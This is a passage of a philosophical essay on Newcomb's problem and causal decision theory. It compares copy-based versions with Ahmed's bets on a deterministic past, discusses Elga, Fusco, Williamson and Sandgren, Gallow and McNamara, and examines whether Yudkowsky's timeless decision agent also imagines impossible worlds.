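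The objection about choice is harder to answer. Bob wants to know what he would get by choosing one box, but if he imagines an outside force moving his hand, he learns only what he would get if he took one box without choosing it. Similarly, a person deciding whether to apologise to a friend doesn't consider what would happen if a spasm made him say "sorry".

Lewis's version of the story works better here than the one with an outside force. The extra neurons fire before the act and lead Nixon to press the button, so he isn't a puppet. Similarly, a glitch at 7:59 might make the million a little more attractive to Bob. If he then thinks it over as usual and takes one box on purpose, it is hard to deny that he has made a choice.

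Bob also doesn't need the power to break his own hardware. Lewis defended a similar claim about laws of nature in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), and philosophers now call the position local miracle compatibilism. *The Explanatory Power of Local Miracle Compatibilism* (Pendergraft 2011) defends it against an objection by Carl Ginet. On this view, people can sometimes act differently than they do even if determinism is true, and if they did, some actual law would often not have been a law. But nobody can do anything that would itself be, or cause, a violation of a law. Bob's one-boxing would likewise come after the glitch and would not cause it.

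But the glitch also means that the imagined Bob does not choose by running C, which is how Bob is trying to decide at 8AM. The causal theorist can reply that this happens with any rejected option, since C never outputs the acts it rejects. C never outputs them on Yudkowsky's theory either, but there the agent does not yet know which acts those are. Bob is certain, before he decides, that the glitch he imagines does not occur.

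Bob also evaluates his two options under different conditions. If he two-boxes, do(two-box) changes nothing, so he evaluates two-boxing with working hardware and one-boxing with hardware that slipped.

### Which belief to suspend

Imagining an act that C does not select always means giving something up, so the dispute is about what Bob should give up. Causal theorists have a general policy of holding fixed whatever the act does not affect, but this policy does not imply that Bob should imagine the slip.

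Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explains the difficulty that arises when the laws of nature are deterministic. We want to say that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the universe would still have begun in the same state. Both claims seem true if we hold fixed everything causally independent of the choice, but standard theories have to give up at least one of them. Gallow looks for a theory that keeps both.

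Bob faces a small-scale version of this problem. His act at 8AM affects neither what the copy did nor whether his hardware was working a moment earlier, so under the policy he must hold both fixed. If he does, and then supposes that he one-boxes after the copy two-boxed, he gets Yudkowsky's contradiction again. To conclude that the box would be empty, he has to make an exception for the hardware, but causal independence gives him no reason to make it for the hardware rather than for the copy.

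Lewis's ranking would break the tie, because it places a later departure from actual history above an earlier one. But his reasons for the ranking don't carry over easily to Bob. Lewis tells us to work out the right notion of similarity from the counterfactuals we already accept. Most people accept the one about Nixon, but people disagree about what Bob would find in the box. Lewis also warns, following Jonathan Bennett, that counterfactuals would become useless if we allowed much back-tracking, because we know far too little to work out how the past would have differed. But Bob knows that the copy would have one-boxed, and nothing else about that different past affects his winnings.

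Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, breaks the tie differently, by taking the Predictor to be reliable in nearby possible worlds as well as in the actual one. In the nearest world where Bob one-boxes, the Predictor has therefore foreseen his choice and filled the box. Gibbard and Harper treat the box's contents as causally independent of the choice, meaning that the box would be full if Bob took one box exactly when it would be full if he took both. On Dorst's reading, this equivalence is false. If the Predictor is right in every nearby world, Gibbard and Harper's formula assigns $1,000,000 to one-boxing and $1,000 to two-boxing, so a theory designed to support two-boxing recommends one-boxing.

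Dorst defends this reading by asking how a player could trust the Predictor if he thought it went wrong in many nearby worlds, since for all he knows he lives in one of them. This confuses two kinds of nearness. A world can be near in Lewis's sense, because it matches actual history until 7:59, even though Bob is certain he doesn't live in it. The causal theorist can therefore trust the Predictor completely and still say that it was wrong in the nearest one-boxing world.

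Dorst's other argument is that if I go to the zoo today, then a year ago I was one year away from going, and if I don't go, I wasn't. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, my choice today would therefore affect how things were last year. Lewis could reply that his claim covers only conditionals in which each half is entirely about its own time. Being a year away from a zoo trip is partly a fact about today, whereas how much money is in the box at 7:30 is a fact only about 7:30. Dorst can still conclude that causal theorists who define their theory by counterfactuals must say which counterfactuals they mean.

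Philosophers dispute how much depends on the answer. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) says philosophers often think that one-boxing is right if the prediction would have been different had the player chosen differently, and that the dominance argument succeeds if it would not. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can accept the back-tracking conditionals and still keep the dominance argument. Carlson argues that this defence fails. If he is right, the causal theorist can't let Bob suspend his belief about the copy.

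Yudkowsky's own remarks do not all favour the full box. Arguing against the idea that a fixed future makes choice pointless, he writes that imagining a different choice "is disruption enough", because it already violates the law connecting the choice to the agent's earlier state. He sees no benefit in adding further disruptions to restore later events. Taken on its own, this is close to Lewis's advice to make one break, leave everything before it alone, and see what follows, which gives Bob an empty box. Yudkowsky avoids this result only by making the break in the output of C, so that the copy's act changes along with Bob's. Since we can't observe what would have followed from decisions nobody made, he thinks we should imagine them in whatever way leads agents to do well. By that standard, Bob should keep his trust in the hardware and give up his belief about the copy, because agents who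 reason like this get the million. Causal theorists answer that such agents profit from what their copies did at 7AM, and that how they imagine things at 8AM can't improve what the copies did.

Bob's imagined world is therefore contradictory only if he keeps all of the first three premises in it, as he did when he added that both he and the copy were running without error. A causal theorist who says instead that Bob's hardware made an error is describing a consistent world, though Bob is certain it is not the actual one. Yudkowsky's complaint then becomes one about relevance, namely why an agent who is certain that his hardware works should judge an option by what he would get if it didn't.

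It would be absurd for a driver choosing between two roads to judge one on the assumption that his brakes work and the other on the assumption that they fail. The causal theorist will say that the comparison is unfair, because failed brakes would cause the crash, whereas Bob's glitch would not empty the box. The box was already empty, and the glitch only explains how he came to take only that box. But Bob is certain that there will be no glitch, and if he takes one box without a glitch, the million is in it.

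## The same difficulty under deterministic laws of nature

Academic philosophers reached a problem very like Bob's, without any copy or Predictor, by starting from the possibility that the laws of nature are deterministic. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) follows Lewis in calling laws deterministic if any two worlds that obey them and match at one moment also match at every other moment.

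Suppose that our laws are like this, and that a woman called Clara keeps her hand down at noon. Now consider three claims:

- A century ago, the world was in exactly the state it was actually in.
- The actual laws have held without exception ever since.
- Clara raises her hand at noon.

The past and the laws together imply that she keeps her hand down, so they cannot both hold if she raises it. McNamara (2024) points out in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that if the nearest world in which she raises her hand had to match ours in both its past and its laws, a contradiction would be true there.

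Theorists usually avoid this by letting either the laws or the past vary. Lewis varies the laws by allowing a small miracle just before the act. Cian Dorr keeps the laws and varies the past. On his view, if Clara had raised her hand, atoms would have been arranged slightly differently all the way back, but no difference would have been large enough to notice.

Clara only needs to believe that the laws are deterministic to see that the three claims conflict, even if she doesn't know what the past was like or what she will do.

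### A bet on the distant past

In work published in 2013 and 2014, Arif Ahmed used this conflict to construct counterexamples to causal decision theory. In one of them, H is a claim about the exact state of the world at some moment in the distant past, and L is a system of deterministic laws. Clara must choose between two bets. She is certain that L is true, that H and L together guarantee that she takes bet A, and that L and the falsity of H guarantee that she takes bet B. In McNamara's version the payoffs are:

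| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Bet B | wins $10 | loses $1 |

If Clara takes bet A, H is true and she wins $1. If she takes bet B, H is false and she loses $1. She knows both of these things before she chooses, yet the causal rule recommends bet B:

1. H is about the distant past, which Clara can't affect. On Lewis's account, the nearest world in which she chooses differently matches ours until shortly before her choice, so H is true there if it is true here.
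2. If H is true, bet A would win her $1 and bet B would win her $10. If H is false, bet A would cost her $10 and bet B would cost her $1.
3. Write *h* for her probability that H is true. Then EU(A) = *h* − 10(1 − *h*) = 11*h* − 10, and EU(B) = 10*h* − (1 − *h*) = 11*h* − 1.
4. Bet B comes out $9 ahead whatever *h* is, so she takes it.
5. Since she took bet B, H is false, and she loses $1.

| *h* | Causal value of bet A | Causal value of bet B |
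|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −$9.89 | −$0.89 |
| 0.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 0.99 | $0.89 | $9.89 |

Given L, nobody can take bet A and lose $10, and nobody can take bet B and win $10. These two outcomes are Clara's mismatched worlds, and the whole $9 advantage comes from comparing them with the worlds that can occur. If she expects to take bet B, she accepts a certain loss of $1 to avoid a loss of $10 that she knows cannot happen.

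Many philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem will not take bet B. Boris Kment, whom McNamara cites, compares taking it to betting that you won't take the bet you are taking. Others feel bound to accept bet B because the dominance argument for two-boxing also supports it. The state of the past is settled, Clara can't influence it, and bet B pays more either way.

### When a hypothesis rules out the act

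Bet B wins by $9 only if bet A has a definite value when H is false, and under one standard version of the causal rule, bet A has no value in that case. Lewis's formula averages over dependency hypotheses. It defines the value of an act *a* under a hypothesis *K*, written *V(a, K)*, as the average value of the worlds in which the agent does *a* and *K* is true. McNamara quotes Brian Hedden's objection that if a hypothesis may specify anything the act doesn't causally affect, it may specify the whole past and all the laws. Under determinism, some hypotheses will then be inconsistent with some of the available acts. If no world contains both *a* and *K*, *V(a, K)* is undefined because there are no values to average.

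Suppose Clara gives 60 per cent confidence to the hypothesis that H and L are both true, and 40 per cent to the hypothesis that H is false and L is true. Then:

EU(A) = 0.6 · $1 + 0.4 · *V*(A, H false and L true)

The last term has no value, so neither does the sum. An evidential theorist can leave the term out because the probability that H is false, given that Clara takes bet A, is zero. The causal theorist can't, because he weights each hypothesis by Clara's confidence in it before she supposes any act. In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, Toby Solomon argues that this difficulty comes from the reasoning behind two-boxing. That reasoning gives positive weight to combinations of acts and states that are inconsistent and have no sensible value.

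Bob's payoff table has the same gap, although a $0 entry hides it. If a hypothesis specifies only that the box is empty whatever he does, one-boxing is worth $0. His act also has no effect on his state at 7AM, what the copy did, or whether the hardware worked properly. If the hypothesis also specifies these facts and the rules the hardware runs by, no consistent world in which he one-boxes fits it.

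James Joyce replied to Ahmed that such cases are not the kind of decision to which the dominance argument applies. According to *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024), Joyce holds that if the deterministic theory is true, one of the agent's two options is impossible for her, though she doesn't know which. She can therefore ignore the cases in which the theory is true and decide by the others. But Clara is certain of L, so she would have no cases left to decide by.

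### Elga's impossibility proof

A causal theorist might hope that some new version of the theory will give sensible advice about all these bets. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a very wide class of theories cannot. He begins with two verdicts that causal theorists want to keep:

- Someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and thinks a deterministic theory more likely true than not, should affirm it when asked.
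- Someone who faces a problem with the structure of Newcomb's should choose the dominant option.

Elga tests these with two decisions between the same two acts. In the first, Clara affirms L by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she wants only to be right. In the second, H is the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with L, guarantees that she raises her hand. The truth of H is worth *M* to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a much smaller *T*. If *M* is a million and *T* is a thousand, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, and keeping her hand down corresponds to two-boxing.

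His proof covers every theory on which an act's value is its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. Evidential decision theory and the usual causal theories are all of this kind, and differ only in what they mean by "supposition". Whatever they mean, each must assign probabilities to four cases:

| | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
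| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The two zeros mark impossible combinations. If L is true and she raises her hand, H must be true, and if L is true and she keeps it down, H must be false. The proof then takes three steps:

1. In the first decision, raising her hand wins if L is true, which has probability *a*. Keeping it down wins if L is false, which has probability *d* + *f*. So the first verdict requires *a* > *d* + *f*.
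2. In the second decision, raising her hand is worth *M*(*a* + *b*), and keeping it down is worth *Md* + *T*. The second verdict requires the latter to be larger however big *M* is compared with *T*, so *a* + *b* cannot exceed *d*.
3. Together these give *d* + *f* < *a* ≤ *d* − *b*, so *b* + *f* would have to be negative, which is impossible for probabilities.

To two-box, Clara must think H at least as likely supposing she keeps her hand down as supposing she raises it. But if she keeps it down, H can be true only if L is false. So the more she insists that her act makes no difference to H, the more probable she must think it that L is false, supposing she keeps her hand down, and that makes denying L look like a good bet.

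Elga's second result is that if Clara thinks L more likely than not, she cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed, even though she is certain that she influences neither. Holding both fixed means that H and L each keep their original probability whichever act she supposes. When she supposes raising her hand, H is true in every case in which L is true, so P(H) is at least P(L). When she supposes keeping it down, H and L are never both true, so P(H) + P(L) is at most 1. Together, these inequalities imply that P(L) is at most one half.

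Elga thinks a causal theorist can reasonably reject either verdict, or the assumption that an act's value is its expected value on a supposition. He doesn't say which to reject, and writes that the appeal of each "makes me wish I did not have to choose".

### Fusco's changing probabilities

Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it refutes causal decision theory. The proof shows that no single set of probabilities can support both verdicts. Clara starts both decisions with the same probabilities, but they may change before she acts, because an agent learns about herself while she deliberates.

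Fusco illustrates this with an agent who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to nearby Secaucus. A very accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the agent was expected to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she was expected to go. The agent is 75 per cent confident that she will stay. On the causal rule, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. The more she leans towards staying, the more confident she becomes that the money is in Hoboken, and the better staying looks.

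Now suppose the agent starts with the same probabilities but faces a different offer. A predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus that she can get only by going there. This is a Newcomb problem in which going gets her $5 more than staying, whatever the predictor did. As she leans towards going, she becomes increasingly sure that her account is empty. She therefore ends with different probabilities than in the earlier problem.

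Fusco treats the laws of nature as another accurate predictor. When Clara considers affirming L, she leans towards raising her hand and becomes confident of H. In the Newcomb problem, she leans the other way and becomes confident that H is false. So she can give both of Elga's verdicts without calculating both from the same probabilities.

If Clara faces both decisions at once, as an opponent might insist, she faces a third decision, with the payoffs added together. Suppose she gets $1,000 for keeping her hand down and $2,000 for a correct verdict on L. Keeping her hand down no longer dominates, because if L is true she gets more by raising it. Fusco's version of the theory permits raising it. If the prize for a correct verdict is only $100, keeping her hand down dominates again.

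Fusco's reply works against Elga's proof, but it doesn't help Clara with Ahmed's bet on the past. Bet B is $9 ahead of bet A at every value of *h*, so no change in her probabilities during deliberation can make the causal rule favour bet A. The reply also doesn't remove the impossible combinations. Fusco describes a version of the New Jersey story in which the predictor uses a deterministic theory that the agent is certain is true. Fusco still treats the prediction as independent of the agent's choice, so an agent who is 75 per cent confident that she will stay must, on the supposition that she goes, give a probability of 0.75 to a true theory having predicted that she would stay. Fusco leaves open what that imagined world is like, because she aims to show that causal theorists can give advice without deciding whether the past or the laws would have been different.

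### Keeping the laws by admitting impossible worlds

Williamson and Sandgren set out to decide what the imagined world is like, starting from Ahmed's other bet. A scientist is nearly certain that L is true and has to endorse or deny it in a paper. She cares only about being right. On Lewis's account, she can reason as follows:

- Suppose she endorses L and is right. If she had denied it, a small miracle would have preceded her denial, so L would have been false and she would still have been right.
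- Suppose instead that she denies L, but would have been right to endorse it. Then the nearest world in which she endorses it obeys L and shares our past until just before her choice. If our world obeyed L too, she would have endorsed it here. She didn't, so L is false and her denial is correct.

Either way, if endorsing L would be right, denying it would be right too. Causal decision theory therefore lets her deny a theory she is almost sure is true. Dorr's account avoids this by holding the laws fixed and varying the past instead, but Williamson and Sandgren construct a matching bet against it. In their case, the scientist is convinced of determinism, and her paper is about whether the universe was ever in a certain state. An account that varies the past lets her deny that the universe was ever in that state, even though she is almost sure it was.

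One of the two proposed repairs holds both the past and the laws fixed and accepts that the resulting world is impossible. In the nearest world in which the scientist denies L, the past before her choice is unchanged and L still holds, but she does what the past and L together rule out. Endorsing L would then be right if and only if L is true, so under the causal rule she should bet on whichever claim she finds more likely.

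This proposal needs a new ranking of worlds. Some impossible worlds must count as nearer than some possible ones, and a world must become more remote with each impossibility it contains beyond the initial one it requires. Without that penalty, the nearest world in which the scientist doesn't endorse L might be one in which she both endorses it and doesn't, since that world keeps one more fact about the actual world. She would then still win the bet she had declined to make. Daniel Nolan, whose theory the proposal adapts, contrasts a world in which every sentence is true, which is very unlike ours, with one in which Hobbes secretly squares the circle and everything else is normal.

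This repair requires giving up a rule of inference. If the scientist had denied L, the past and the laws would both have been the same, but it doesn't follow that what they jointly imply would have been true. Wolfgang Schwarz, who suggested something similar in 2014, worried about how to assign values to contradictory outcomes. Williamson and Sandgren answer that a world's value depends on which of the outcomes the agent cares about occur in it. That works for the scientist, because she cares only about whether she wins. It is harder to apply to Bob, because his mismatched world supports two different figures for his winnings.

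### Betting on the actual world

Their other repair keeps the theory of counterfactuals but reinterprets the bet. It treats "the actual world" as a rigid designator, an expression that picks out the same thing whichever possible world we are discussing. The scientist is then betting that the actual world obeys L. If she had denied L, some law would have been broken in the world where she did so, but the laws of this world would not have changed, so her denial would still have been wrong.

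This reading avoids impossible worlds but raises two problems. A claim about the laws of one particular world is true in every possible world or in none, so theories of probability that use only possible worlds give it a probability of 1 or 0, even though the scientist is unsure of it. A causal theorist also still has to address a bet on L read in the ordinary way. Williamson and Sandgren propose that such a bet is not a genuine decision, because it violates a requirement that a dependency hypothesis, if true, would still be true whatever the agent did.

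The reading also leads the causal rule to recommend some absurd bets. In one example, accepting a bet loses the agent $10 if she actually accepts it and wins her $100 if she actually declines it. If she is 90 per cent sure that she will decline, the rule values accepting at 0.9 · $100 − 0.1 · $10 = $89, so it recommends accepting even though she can only lose money by doing so.

Both repairs also make Ahmed's bet on the past a well-formed decision, and the causal rule still recommends the sure loss. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine them with Selective Causal Decision Theory, a change to the rule itself that they had proposed in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020). It discards any outcome that the agent knows would violate the actual laws and rescales the remaining probabilities. For Clara, the only remaining outcomes are a $1 win on bet A and a $1 loss on bet B, so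 she takes bet A.

Applied to Bob, the same rule discards his mismatched worlds, because he knows that they would violate the rules his hardware follows. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The rule therefore recommends one-boxing, which conflicts with the view of causal theorists who want to two-box in every Newcomb problem. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the selective theory can always recommend two-boxing, which its inventors hoped it would.

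Kment's theory seems to have the same consequence. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, the agent evaluates each act by assuming that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect. For Bob, one-boxing is compatible with those facts only if the copy one-boxed.

### Gallow's rejected principle

Gallow traces the difficulty to four claims. Suppose the laws are deterministic and no one ever breaks them, and you have just chosen one of two options. The following all seem true:

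1. If you had chosen the other option, there would have been no miracle.
2. If you had chosen the other option, the universe would have started in the same state.
3. If you had chosen the other option, some things that are true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been true in some situation, anything they jointly guarantee would have been true as well.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 together imply that everything that is true would still have been true if you had chosen differently, which contradicts claim 3. Lewis rejects claim 1 and Dorr rejects claim 2. Gallow accepts both and rejects claim 4.

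He evaluates such conditionals with causal graphs. In his version of the bet on the laws, the agent is certain that there are never any miracles:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

On Lewis's account, an agent who takes bet A would have received $11 by taking bet B, and an agent who takes bet B would have received nothing by taking bet A. The causal rule therefore recommends the bet that pays $1 over the one that pays $10. In Gallow's graph, no arrow runs from the choice to whether there is a miracle, so the agent holds "no miracle" fixed and takes the bet that pays $10. The same reasoning applies to a bet on the initial state of the universe, using a second graph with a variable for that state.

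Gallow acknowledges that one can easily draw a graph that gives the answer one wants. He observes that one could draw an arrow from his cutting his toenails in November 2016 to Donald Trump's election victory. So he also offers a theory of when a graph correctly represents causal influence.

Each of Gallow's graphs leaves out a variable that would reveal the conflict, much as Bob's graph leaves out the output of the computation. Gallow argues openly for rejecting claim 4, whereas the issue never comes up in Bob's calculation. Gallow's approach also does not obviously prevent Clara's sure loss on H. That loss came from holding the past fixed, and his theory holds it fixed too.

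### Letting the question decide what stays fixed

McNamara agrees with Lewis that what we hold fixed depends on context, but thinks Lewis's ranking captures only part of this dependence. In one of his examples, borrowed from Dorr, a philosopher has spent his career correctly defending L. According to Lewis's ranking, if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern, he would have spent his career defending a falsehood, because getting the glass there would have taken a miracle. Nobody would accept this in a debate about whether L is true. McNamara concludes that we hold fixed the answer to whatever question the context makes salient.

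The salient question in a decision is usually the one whose answers label the columns of the payoff table. These answers must be causally independent of the agent's options, and each must be compatible with every option. For the scientist, the question is whether L is true, so she endorses L. In Newcomb's problem, it is how much money is in the opaque box, so the player takes both boxes. McNamara's hypotheses therefore need not specify everything outside the agent's influence, which avoids Hedden's undefined values.

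But Ahmed's bet on the past has two accurate tables. If Clara leaves a little room for doubt about L, she can also set out her payoffs like this:

| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | wins $1 | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Bet B | loses $1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |

Suppose she is 99 per cent sure of L and splits the rest evenly. Bet A is then worth about 95 cents, and bet B about minus 95 cents. In the original table, with columns for H alone, bet B comes out $9 ahead. Combining the two sets of columns doesn't help, because two of the resulting cells would be impossible. McNamara is sure that bet A is right, so he extends the theory to contexts in which more than one question is salient, and argues that the result avoids Ahmed's counterexamples.

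The drawback is that the advice an agent receives now depends on which questions count as salient. Elga had already considered theories in which supposition works differently in different decisions. He thought it would be hard to say in general how a decision determines what to hold fixed, especially when it combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

Bob's game shows the difficulty. His usual table has columns for a full and an empty box, but he could also use these:

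| | Both machines run without error | Some error, box full | Some error, box empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This table is as accurate as Clara's second one and meets the same conditions. If Bob trusts the hardware, the table strongly favours one-boxing. McNamara thinks Newcomb's problem differs in important ways from the bet on the past, but he has in mind a reliable predictor, not an exact copy. With a copy, a contextualist who wants Bob to two-box has to explain why the question about the box should override the question about the hardware.

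### Breaking a law and breaking arithmetic

The two debates match closely, but not at every point:

| | Clara's bet on the past | Bob's game with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The past state and the laws | The copy's choice and the working hardware |
| What follows if the act differs | The laws have an exception | One computation has two outputs |
| Kind of impossibility | Physical | Logical |
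| What the agent must know | How the past state and the laws fix her act | That both machines correctly run the same computation |
| Consistent alternatives | A small miracle, or a different past | A hardware fault, or a different state at 7AM |

A world in which something breaks one of our laws is physically impossible, but we can describe it consistently because the laws could have been different. No change in the laws would make it consistent for one computation to have two outputs, so Yudkowsky's charge looks more serious than Ahmed's.

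The difference is smaller than it looks, because Clara can escape her contradiction by supposing a small miracle, just as Bob can escape his by supposing a hardware fault. But neither can hold fixed everything that the act doesn't affect.

Elga's second result applies to Bob almost word for word, with L as "both machines run without error" and H as "the copy one-boxed". If there is no error, the copy one-boxed if and only if Bob one-boxes. So if he thinks the hardware is more likely than not to work, he can't hold fixed both its reliability and the probability that the copy one-boxed.

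Deterministic laws cause no trouble in most decisions. When Clara decides whether to take an umbrella, she gets equally wet whether she imagines a few extra neurons firing or a slightly different arrangement of atoms long ago. The difference between the two matters only when her payoff depends on the laws or on the past facts that determine her act. Ahmed has to invent strange bets to create such a case, and nobody could in practice identify the past state they mention. In Bob's game the relevant past is only an hour old, and the Predictor has recorded it as money in a box. A causal theorist who tells Clara to refuse bet B, because it wins only in a world she knows to be impossible, needs to explain why Bob should still count the extra $1,000.

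## Models in which every copy changes together, and whether they escape the charge

Williamson and Sandgren's selective rule discards mismatched worlds once they have turned up in the calculation. Yudkowsky prefers a graph in which they never turn up. Bob's four-variable graph could represent the match between him and his copy only by packing the unknown answer into "state of mind". Yudkowsky gives that answer a node of its own and calls the result a timeless decision diagram. For the game with the copy it has these arrows:

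- state at 7AM → copy's choice → box
- state at 7AM → act
- output of C → copy's choice
- output of C → act

"State at 7AM" now covers only the physical facts that someone could read off the hardware, which settle that both machines carry out C. Nobody can read off what C outputs without running it or finding a shortcut. The probability of a complete course of events becomes:

P(state, output, copy, box, act) = P(state) · P(output) · P(copy | state, output) · P(box | copy) · P(act | state, output)

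If both machines are sound, the copy's choice and the act each equal the output with probability 1.

Yudkowsky calls the output node latent, meaning that we never observe it directly. We learn what 678 × 987 is from something physical that works it out, such as a screen, a sheet of paper or our own mental arithmetic. He claims that uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. If two screens show the product, what we see on one is evidence about the other until we know the product, and after that it adds nothing. He denies that he is positing a realm of numbers that acts on machines.

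### Setting the output instead of the act

Put a timeless agent in Bob's place. She evaluates an option by intervening on the output node and letting the change run down every arrow that leaves it:

EU(*a*) = Σₒ *u(o)* · P(*o* | do(C outputs *a*))

If C outputs "one-box", the copy one-boxed, the Predictor filled the box, and she gets $1,000,000. If C outputs "two-box", the copy two-boxed, the box is empty, and she gets $1,000. She therefore one-boxes. Neither figure depends on how likely she thinks she is to one-box, whereas both of Bob's values rise and fall with *q*.

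She doesn't have to be certain that the Predictor ran C. Suppose she gives this probability *g* and thinks that otherwise the contents of the box don't depend on her. One-boxing then beats two-boxing by an expected 1,000,000*g* − 1,000 dollars, so she one-boxes whenever *g* is above one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky stresses that someone can accept the diagram's probabilities without accepting this rule. He separates the two because beliefs are easier to argue about than choices. Someone who prefers a 30 per cent chance of vanilla ice cream to a 60 per cent chance of chocolate may dislike chocolate, but someone who looks at vanilla ice cream and concludes that it is chocolate has made a mistake.

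Bob could take him up on the offer. He could adopt the new diagram as a picture of his situation and go on intervening on his act:

| Intervention | Copy's choice | Chance of a full box | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(C outputs "one-box") | one-box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| do(C outputs "two-box") | two-box | 0 | $1,000 |
| do(act = one-box) | whatever C outputs | *q* | $1,000,000*q* |
| do(act = two-box) | whatever C outputs | *q* | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 |

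The last two rows are the values he had before, so the diagram alone does not refute him. But it does show that to set his act, he now has to cut the arrow that runs to it from the output of C. His act is then no longer what C outputs, so, as with the painted calculator screen, he can't also say that his hardware is working.

Yudkowsky also complains that Bob used one graph to predict a thousand strangers and a different one for himself, and asks, "Why does Bob think he is a special case?" The timeless agent uses the same graph for herself as for anyone else. If she is 60 per cent confident that she will one-box, she is 60 per cent confident that the box is full, just as an onlooker would be. The complaint is weaker than it looks, since Bob can reply that he uses a single graph to compute two quantities, one for forecasting and one for choosing.

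### The evidential agent and the chewing gum

Evidential decision theory also recommends one-boxing, so a critic may wonder what the extra node is for. Nozick asked one-boxers in 1969 to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases with a similar structure in which nearly everyone prefers the dominant act. Yudkowsky answers with a case about chewing gum. A gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, and the gum itself protects them:

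| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose that 95 per cent of chewers and 5 per cent of non-chewers have the gene. Then about 85 per cent of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 15 per cent of non-chewers. A simple evidential agent avoids gum, although gum would help him whether or not he has the gene.

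A causal theorist can already distinguish the gum case from Newcomb's problem. He sees the value of committing at 6AM to one-box, but he would see no point in committing to avoid gum, because that can't change his genes.

The timeless diagram has to specify which decision procedure each person runs. If everyone were a causal theorist, everyone would start chewing as soon as the study came out, and chewing would stop being evidence of the gene. So Yudkowsky supposes that people without the gene all run one decision procedure, which outputs "avoid gum", and that carriers all run another, which outputs "chew". The gene affects which procedure a person runs but not what either procedure outputs, which is a matter of mathematics. A timeless agent who has the gene asks what would happen if the carriers' procedure output "avoid gum" instead. The same number of people would have the gene, but 99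 per cent of them would die of abscesses instead of 89 per cent. So she chews, as a causal theorist would, by the same rule that made her one-box.

Yudkowsky then makes the same charge against the evidential agent that he made against Bob. A gene carrier who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" imagines his own choice changing while every other carrier goes on chewing. If all the carriers run the same computation, then in the world he imagines, that computation has one output in him and another in everyone else.

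This is less damaging than the charge against Bob, partly because the carriers are not exact copies. One person asks what is best for Mary and another what is best for Norman, and Yudkowsky says only that these are "in a sense" the same computation.

An evidential agent imagines the contradictory world only if he applies his rule carelessly. If he isn't sure which procedure he runs and supposes that he avoids gum, he concludes that he runs the non-carriers' procedure, which is consistent. If he knows that he runs the carriers' procedure but not yet what it outputs, he knows that he has the gene, and nothing he supposes about his choice will make him doubt it. He therefore compares 89 per cent with 99 and chews. In general, an agent with coherent beliefs who conditions on something he considers possible never gives weight to a world he knows to be contradictory. Bob, however, imagines such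 a world even when he follows his rule correctly, unless he supposes that something breaks.

### The worlds a timeless agent imagines

Near the end of his paper, Yudkowsky concedes that the timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds. Her computation has only one output, "one-box", so when she works out what would happen if she two-boxed, she imagines a fixed calculation having a different output. She does this for every option except the one she takes.

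Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that randomizing does not let the agent escape the charge. A good decision procedure may output an instruction to toss a coin, but that instruction is itself determinate. If *f* is the procedure, *x* is the problem and *f(x)* is *b*, then to evaluate another option *c* the agent has to ask what would happen if *f(x)* were *c*, even though *f(x)* could not be *c*.

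Yudkowsky therefore claims that Bob imagines "knowably impossible worlds", while any impossible worlds the timeless agent imagines are ones she does not yet know to be impossible. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the product of two numbers can still know that two sound calculators can't give different answers.

So the defence of the timeless agent rests on something she doesn't know. It would be in trouble if she did know it.

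Suppose first that she has one-boxed many times and is 99.9 per cent sure that she will do so again. Yudkowsky says that this is not knowledge, as long as she allows the tiniest possibility that more thinking will change her answer. Her calculation doesn't use her confidence, so it is unaffected too. Bob's position is different, because a mismatch is impossible however much he doubts his own choice.

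But Bob can use the same defence. If a tiny doubt about her decision excuses the timeless agent, it is hard to see why a tiny doubt about a transistor, which is enough to make his mismatched world consistent, doesn't excuse him. She can reply that her doubt is about the decision she is trying to make, while his is about a malfunction that has nothing to do with it. That is a good reason to prefer her way of imagining things, but the objection to Bob is now that his doubt is irrelevant, and no longer that his world is contradictory.

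Now suppose that she can prove what she will do. The proof is easy, because her rule compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and outputs the act with the larger figure. Yudkowsky writes that taking one box is the fixed output of a timeless computation in this problem, so a timeless agent who has read his paper knows her decision in advance. If she then imagines two-boxing, she imagines a world that she knows to be impossible.

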